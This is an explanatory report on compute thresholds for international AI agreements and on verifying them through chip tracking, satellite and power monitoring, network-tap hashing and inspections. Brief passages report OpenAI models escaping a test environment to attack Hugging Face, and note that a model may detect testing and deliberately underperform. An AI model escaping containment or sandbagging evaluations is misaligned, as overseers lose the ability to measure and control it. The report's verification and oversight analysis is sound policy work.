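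The forum post goes further and calls the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. This is partly right, since many proposals assume that dangerous training will need clusters large enough to monitor. But 10²⁶ FLOP would still take ten thousand H100 chips almost four months at full speed, and a site of that size is hard to hide. Kaplan's figures are a much bigger problem for the specific number in California's law than for compute thresholds in general.

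### Compute that a threshold misses

A threshold on training also doesn't account for how the model is used afterward. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they do better with more time. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the compute that trained the 70-billion-parameter model could instead produce 45 trillion tokens of its output. A developer might use this compute for very long reasoning, or to run thousands of copies that work as a team. A treaty could limit the compute available for inference, but the same chips serve ordinary customers, and regulators couldn't tell from the total whether it was helping a million people with homework or running an automated laboratory.

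OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much a model's capability can change after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, o3 at its highest setting is 0.74 units ahead of GPT-4o. The frontier as a whole moved about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals roughly sixteen months of progress. A threshold can count the reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, but it will miss whatever part of the gain comes from letting o3 think for longer.

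Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. A student model with 7 billion parameters takes only 4.2 × 10²² FLOP to train on a trillion tokens of a stronger model's output. It will usually be weaker than its teacher, but much stronger than one would expect from the compute used to train it. The recitals of the EU AI Act count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which helps when one company owns both models. If another company owns the teacher, the student's developer may not know how much compute was used. Counting the teacher's whole training run would solve this in theory, but the rules would then cover almost every small company that has trained a model on a chatbot's answers.

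Another gap opens when a developer spreads training over many sites. Each site can train a copy of the model on different data and exchange updates only occasionally, so the sites do not need the very fast connections of a single data centre. Ten sites that each contribute 9 × 10²³ FLOP would all be below MIRI's upper line, but their total would be nine times the line. The remedy in the text is to add up all the compute that goes into one model, wherever and whenever it is used. The same clause stops a developer from training up to the limit and then starting a "new" run from the same weights. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly argue that monitoring must extend to every combination of chips that could together exceed the threshold. Adding up the compute does not solve the separate problem of finding all the sites.

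### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold tracks risk more closely because it applies to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies already use such thresholds in their own safety policies. They treat equally capable models alike, whether the models are small and efficient, large and inefficient, or distilled from another model. A huge model that only forecasts the weather can be exempt.

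The drawback of testing is that it requires a model, and once a model exists, somebody could steal it or it could do harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from their testing environment when they attacked Hugging Face. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task with one set of instructions and succeed with better tools or a hundred attempts, so a poor score shows only that these testers did not find the ability. A developer that would face burdensome duties if its model crossed the threshold has little reason to look harder. The model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Testers can partly counter this by training the model briefly on the task, which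 often brings out a hidden ability, but this requires access to the weights or the developer's cooperation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an option in between, a limit on pretraining loss. Loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. Better algorithms lower the loss just as extra compute does, so a limit on loss, unlike a compute threshold, would not become weaker as algorithms improve. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree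 not to pass a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this, but an inspector who looked only at compute would miss the rest. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason.

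Loss also has weaknesses as a legal threshold. It doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would count as equals. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "z". The model would give almost no probability to words containing that letter, so its loss would be very high. They think a limit on loss would be useful, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. A treaty would also need a common text for measuring every model's loss. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it is unlikely to give to Chinese inspectors.

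### Thresholds on the developer

A rule can also select companies by their size. SB 53's stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold was raised from $100 million to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a longer list of criteria, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

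Accountants can check most of these figures, and the financial ones don't become less useful as algorithms improve. A rule that applies to the company also covers the models it uses only internally and its spending on inference. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

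The financial criteria would work poorly in a treaty because a military laboratory or state research institute has no valuation and may have no revenue. They would therefore miss some of the projects that other governments worry about most. Spending is a better measure, but states can hide it in a defence budget. Selecting by size would also miss any small company that could build something dangerous cheaply. California's advisers seem to have moved away from this approach. Their recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) but not yet law, include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of development.

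### Combining the thresholds

The measures can make up for one another's weaknesses if they are applied in the right order. For example, a treaty could require developers to declare any planned training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Testers would then examine the model at agreed points during training and again at the end, and the developer's obligations would depend on the results. A weather model would only have to be registered. A model that was good at finding software flaws might need strong protection for its weights and a restricted release. If a model could automate AI research, its developer might have to stop developing it.

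Under this arrangement, a mistake in setting the compute threshold does less harm. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models go through unnecessary tests, which is much better than an unnecessary ban. Negotiators can therefore set a lower threshold for testing than for prohibition. A dangerous model below the threshold could still go untested, so a treaty would need a power like the European Commission's to extend the rules to a smaller model, for instance when its published scores match those of models already covered.

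A rule that combines conditions can cover developers that meet all of them or developers that meet any one. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the California legislature, describes a proposed measure that would cover only companies that meet a scale threshold and also have systems above a capability threshold set by a new commission. This spares small companies, but it also exempts one that has built a dangerous model on a small budget. Covering any developer that meets either condition would include that company, but it would also include large companies whose systems are harmless. For a treaty meant to prevent catastrophes, the wider rule seems better, provided that the duties for harmless systems are light.

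### Lowering the line over time

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise whenever the leaders train with more compute, or it will gradually cover everybody. But if the aim is to control a particular ability, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Most of the dangers a treaty would address call for a threshold that falls.

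To hold capability constant, the parties would divide the threshold each year by the rate at which efficiency improves. At sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The advantage of writing this schedule into the treaty is that the threshold falls without a new negotiation, and a state that wants to stop it has to persuade the others. But any error in the assumed rate compounds. After three years, the threshold would be eight times too low if the true rate were threefold, and eight times too high if it were twelvefold.

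A compute threshold that falls over time costs smaller developers the most. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because its costs could fall on smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. Kaplan's statement four days later suggests that the gap is much smaller for most Claude models, so the proposed threshold would have been closer to the frontier than Sacks implied. His point about costs still stands, because testing a small model costs about as much as testing a large one. Exempting small developers would help them, but their models could be just as dangerous, so it would be better for the parties to pay for their tests.

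Countries that are trying to catch up would lose as well. If the threshold applies only to new training, companies that already have powerful models can keep using them, while latecomers need permission to build the same thing. Latecomers will see this as a way to protect the leaders' market, and they will be partly right. Applying the same tests and duties to existing models would make the rule fairer, but the leading states would have to agree to it. Inspectors would also have more work each year, because a lower threshold covers more sites, including smaller ones.

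The parties could avoid guessing the rate by tying the compute threshold to measurements. Each year, testers would identify the smallest training run known to have produced a given dangerous ability, and the threshold would move to a fixed fraction of the compute that run used. The leading developers would have to tell a body that included their rivals' governments how much compute they used to train their best models. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published more about their training than they used to, but competitors can infer how efficient a developer's methods are from the exact compute used to train a model.

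## How could hidden chips and data centres be found?

A limit on compute works only if the parties know where the chips are. They could monitor every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a forbidden training run if one of them had kept back a few thousand chips. The first half of verification is therefore to show that no large stock of AI chips lies outside the agreement. (The other half is to check what the declared chips are doing.)

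Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the measures concern sites already under supervision, while fewer deal with tracking new chips or finding undeclared old ones. Their main conclusion is that the search for undeclared chips will fail first as the compute limit falls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes more optimistically that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, though some would need large investments in equipment. Both conclusions can be right, because the difficulty depends heavily on how small a hidden site would have to be.

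### How many chips would a violation take?

If an H100 achieves 40% of its full speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then in one day it does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for a month. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a hundred times as many chip-days. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt of power per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates nearly 1.5 kilowatts from disclosures by the cloud company CoreWeave.

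| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | What an outsider could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | A huge site with its own substation |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 3 days | 9½ months | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 9½ months | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

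A government willing to wait a year would need about 7,900 chips to break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 79 to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 7,900 chips is close to the size that satellites can find, while 79 chips would fit in a shipping container. There are also far more places to search for the smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

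These figures make detection look somewhat easier than it may be. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, in which the H100 runs about twice as fast. On those assumptions, 32 chips could complete the smaller run in a year. Newer chips also need less power for the same amount of computation. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for its Rubin chips as for the previous generation. If that held for training, the year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 2 megawatts.

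### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and does most of the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

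Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and sale until somebody installed it in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, since otherwise an owner could report it broken and repair it later.

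The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factories. For thirteen years, it allowed inspectors to stand at the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller and their abilities are not visible from outside, so inspectors would need to work inside the factory.

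Koopmanschap and Barten think this method would work even under a low compute limit, because inspectors register every chip individually. Losing a few hundred chips in transit would matter more under such a limit, but a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today, and if it became feasible, it would be larger than the data centre it supplied.

Factory tracking doesn't cover chips sold before it began. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship chips equivalent in arithmetic speed to 23 million H100s in 2026, which is more than the whole world owned at the end of 2025. If sales continue at this rate, a register would soon cover most of the world's compute, but each year of delay in starting it would leave many more chips untracked.

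### Checking where chips have gone

After a chip leaves the factory, somebody has to check that it is still at its registered location. The US Congress is considering a law on such checks, the Chip Security Act, to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or location checks by "ping", among other methods.

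In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network delays can also cause it. An unplugged chip can't reply, so an inspector has to check in person.

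Whether this is practical is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia already offers customers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring their chips across data centres. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips.

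A House committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged smuggling (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

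Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. A more basic problem for a treaty is that the law would cover only chips that leave the United States, so it would give China no information about American data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt that tracking through a chip's built-in software would withstand a government determined to defeat it, and think secure versions might take two to five years to develop.

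### Sales records and declarations

The parties would start by declaring the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the number and type of chips, and their serial numbers where available. Few hobbyists would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Because a party could leave chips out of its declaration, inspectors would compare it with the sales records of chip and server makers and ask about any chips that were sold but not declared.

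Public sources already show who owns most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI figures used by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to a named company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI. About 1.1 million more were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners.

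Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could still finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used about 1.2 million at the end of 2025. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had matched only 15% of the world's stock to particular buildings, although it had looked only for large ones.

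Sales records are least useful when the recorded buyer is not the real customer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a US indictment that accuses Super Micro employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed servers on to China. It also describes press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it counted about 86,000. Inspectors would look for this kind of gap, but the count does not show where the other 50,000 chips are.

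Epoch estimated the total amount of smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch's assumptions run from 10% to 80%.

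Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may well know where many of them are, since selling them is legal in China. If China joined an agreement, it would have to declare them. The United States could then compare the declaration with its own estimate of how many chips were smuggled. This would expose a very low declaration, but it could not show whether China had left out 10,000 chips, because the estimate is uncertain by more than a million.

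### Chips made in China

Chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make never appear in the sales records of Western companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's production at 1–2% of American production.

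These numbers are small in a comparison of the two countries' strength, but they are large enough to matter to an inspector, because one per cent of Huawei's output for 2026 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in eleven months. A treaty would therefore need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as at TSMC.

Inspectors could cross-check the factories' figures against the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. But Huawei has used stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. About half of its 2026 chips are also a model that probably uses a more common type of memory, so the check would work best for the chips with the fastest memory.

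### Satellites, heat and electricity

The parties can also look for the buildings. Nearly all the electricity an AI chip uses becomes heat, so a large data centre needs powerful cooling equipment, which is visible from above. Ten thousand H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

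Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them. All three show only the outside of a building, and the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips is the same as on many supermarkets and offices.

Electricity records provide a separate check, if the utility or its government hands them over. Data centres draw power steadily, whereas most buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also draw power steadily, and a steady load doesn't reveal what the machines are calculating. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a data centre. A site with 100 chips would be hard to identify by the size of its load, because millions of ordinary commercial customers each use a similar amount of power.

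All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is trying to, even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure is based on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

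### People and inspections

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Intelligence agencies can recruit or question them, and a treaty can make it safer for them to come forward. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, safe travel documents and protected ways to report. Rewards could also encourage people to report. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create incentives for people who report illegal chip exports, as Senator Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). But if payments are offered internationally, governments may see them as bribes for their citizens to betray their country.

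A whistleblower can reveal a site that satellites would miss, and perhaps explain what it is for. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is hidden, especially in a country that punishes whistleblowers severely.

Tips, images and electricity records can raise suspicion about a site, but only someone going inside can confirm or dispel it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for a challenge inspection. Until the inspectors got in, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Racks of AI chips are unmistakable from inside, so a visit would show clearly whether the building held any that day.

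The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would already need a good idea of where to look. A worse weakness is that each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other would most want to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it.

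### A timetable for the search

Scher and colleagues combine these methods in a plan that starts with the largest clusters, because they are the easiest to find and contain most of the world's AI chips. On the first day, authorities would take charge of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents and stop anyone from removing chips. They would register clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Clusters below 1,000 would move into larger supervised sites, where their owners could keep using them remotely. The smallest clusters, from 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, would take up to two years, although the treaty text gives parties only 120 days to register everything above 16.

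Under the plan, a government can demand reports, seize sales records, question technicians and run undercover operations against smugglers at home. Foreign inspectors would depend more on satellites, electricity data, informants and samples of the sales records. If governments had prepared beforehand, ten days might be enough for an honest one to register its clusters of 1,000 chips. It seems much less likely that a rival could confirm the result by then, because a cluster of that size has few distinctive features from outside and the government itself may be hiding it.

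Scher and colleagues note that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries had difficulty detecting them. An AI agreement could similarly exempt clusters below, say, 1,000 chips. But a single exempt cluster could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so the parties would have to accept a higher compute limit or rely on factory tracking until the old, unregistered chips wore out.

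## How could the use of declared chips be checked?

Knowing where a country's chips are does not reveal what they are being used for. Training a forbidden model and answering customers' questions both consist of multiplying and adding numbers, often on the same machines, and the building looks the same from outside either way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security to describe the task of checking. The prover runs the chips and wants to show that it is following the rules, and the verifier wants to check. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both.

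The verifier needs to establish four things:

- The prover's reports of what its declared chips did are accurate.
- The reported work complies with the rules. (A party could report quite honestly that it had trained a model without permission.)
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no large hidden clusters.

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would choose the one of the four that the verifier checks least well. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it, however good the other checks are.

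### Six layers of verification

They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle help with all four tasks, so a cheat would have to get past several at once.

Security features in the chips could produce reports on how the chips are used. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every job. This would give the most detailed view of any layer, but such features can have flaws. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this general kind. Engineers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

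Network taps are separate devices that record data as it passes between chips or in and out of a data centre. The verifier compares the recordings with the reported jobs. Owners could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips. A badly vetted tap could also be a spying device.

Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. The verifier uses these measurements to estimate how much computing a site has done and checks that the reported jobs account for nearly all of it. The sensors reveal less than a tap does, but they are less precise.

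Whistleblower programmes give employees a safe way to report violations. They are simple and have precedents, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, which works only if the staff cannot lie convincingly. National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the prover's cooperation, but other countries may find it hard to confirm an agency's claims.

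### A check from start to finish

Suppose a data centre reports that its chips ran an approved chatbot throughout March and did no training. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, June 2026) describes how a verifier could check such a report.

The owner keeps a manifest recording what the servers were doing at any given time and which stretches of network traffic belong to each job. Taps on the cables in and out of the site convert the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The owner keeps the traffic and the verifier receives only the hashes. If the owner rewrote its records later, they would no longer match the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner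 a copy of everything the taps send out, so the owner can confirm that they send only hashes.

Some time later, the verifier picks a few hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching traffic into a sealed room at the data centre, where computers confirm that it produces those hashes. The computers then rerun the approved model on the customer's question and compare the new answer with the original. For a training job, they start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The hashes have to match exactly, but as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains, the recalculated numbers only have to agree within a set tolerance, since different hardware rounds slightly differently.

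If all the results match, the verifier learns only that those samples passed. If the owner cannot produce the traffic, it has failed the check. A different result is more ambiguous, because either a false report or faulty equipment could cause it, and an investigation follows in either case.

The verifier can get by with samples because large-scale cheating leaves many false records. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, then

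chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of the records are false. The chance that 3,200 checks find at least one false record is then 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one with the same share of false records. But if only one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would find one about 0.3% of the time, and a 95% chance would take three million checks. Sampling therefore suits a rule against large training runs much better than a rule against a single request for help with a weapon.

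Taps at the edge of the site have another limit, which Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. The taps make it hard to get a secret job's results out through the cables, but they do not directly prevent the job from running. The verifier therefore also has to compare the computing used by confirmed jobs with the total the chips could have done. If confirmed jobs account for nearly all of the chips' capacity in March, for example, too little remains for a violation that month.

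Declared compute is hard to check against chip use because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a training run reported as 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could pass off other work as such repeats. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter cannot by itself confirm even that the declared work ran. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10% error in the power reading is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need eight years for 10²⁶. Power readings are thus far more useful under a high compute limit than under one as low as MIRI's.

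Some checks would also fail for innocent reasons. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even a one-in-a-million rate of false alarms would produce at least one every day. Treating every failed check as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but routinely excusing failures would let a cheat blame violations on faults. The parties would need to learn beforehand which faults are common and agree on what happens after a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster and finally partial penalties.

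### Telling training from inference

Re-running a job shows what it was, but only if the owner hands over its code and weights. Distinguishing training from inference by how the chips behave would be less intrusive.

Large-scale training and inference differ most clearly in how much data groups of chips exchange. In training, the groups usually work on different data and then share their calculated corrections for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, each exchange is 140 gigabytes. In inference, a group of dozens or perhaps a few hundred chips can answer questions without help from other groups, and mostly text passes in and out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot service sends about 200 bytes of packaging with each token. Even with that packaging, 140 gigabytes would be enough for 700,000 answers of a thousand tokens each.

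Scher and Thiergart would therefore divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the network equipment and installing cameras, without seeing any code. The slow connections might also block lawful services that handle images or video. A bigger problem is that methods for spreading training over many sites need little communication and could eventually defeat the limits. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its time generating practice answers, which is inference. A treaty would have to state how to count reinforcement learning.

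Power use is another clue to what a chip is doing. A chip draws more power when it processes a question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than when it writes the answer, which is limited by memory speed. Training has its own pattern. But Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20% less efficient, a loss it could easily accept. They propose letting an inspector read the code once, while an approved job runs, and record the chips' power use and network activity. After that, the inspector would only check that the readings stay close to that baseline, and would ask to see the code again if they don't.

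*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates a related check by measuring the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200. One chip on a test bench is much easier to check than a data center where thousands of chips run different jobs for different customers.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

Checking a job can expose an AI company's most valuable information. Re-running the job requires loading the model's weights, which gives a rival a chance to steal them. The records may also contain customers' conversations, training methods and, at a military site, questions from intelligence analysts. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a government would guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less secure, which *Verification for International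 AI Governance* calls the transparency-security tradeoff.

Exempting military sites would remove the worst of the conflict, but rivals would most expect violations there, and a government could move a forbidden project to an exempt site. Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

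Hashes are the most mature of these tools, and they let the owner commit to its records without showing them. The verifier still has to examine the sampled records, though. One option is to do this in a sealed facility that both sides guard. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the result, while the owner controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. The owner may need to shield the room against radio signals and search people as they leave.

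Another option is a chip that both sides trust. Nvidia and other companies offer Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Confidential Computing may be good enough between a company and a friendly government, but Cankaya doubts that two rival powers could ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a flaw in the silicon's chemical make-up without changing the chip's visible layout. Nuclear arms control experts have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

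Cankaya's alternative is for each side to bring its own computers to the sealed room. Both sets check the same records, and nothing leaves unless their results match. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones such as fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. A dishonest verifier could still leak one bit of information, a yes or a no, each time it deliberately caused a mismatch. Stealing a model with 70 billion weights this way would take about a trillion mismatches. But a single bit could reveal, for example, whether a site does weapons research, so the parties would have to limit how many mismatches they tolerate.

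All of these arrangements also need guards, cameras and occasional visits from foreign inspectors. Many governments would find these measures harder to accept than the hashes.

### Research and ideas

Algorithmic ideas are much harder to check than chips, which is partly why the Oxford report bases its schemes on hardware. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for months. An experiment on a few dozen chips would fall within the sensors' margin of error, so checking a ban on certain research, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, would depend mainly on people rather than sensors.

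Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Governments could track where these experts work and ask for an explanation if, for example, twenty leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town. Such monitoring would be feasible within a year, by their estimate, but it would seriously intrude on people who have done nothing wrong.

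Interviews can reveal what a project is for, which chip records may not. Inspectors can question colleagues separately and compare their answers with each other and the site's records. For example, if a team says it spent the spring on safety tests, its chip records should match that account. But a well-rehearsed team could give consistent false answers. Better lie detectors might help if anyone invented them, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. An honest researcher might also reveal trade secrets while explaining the project, so inspectors would need to agree on the permitted questions beforehand.

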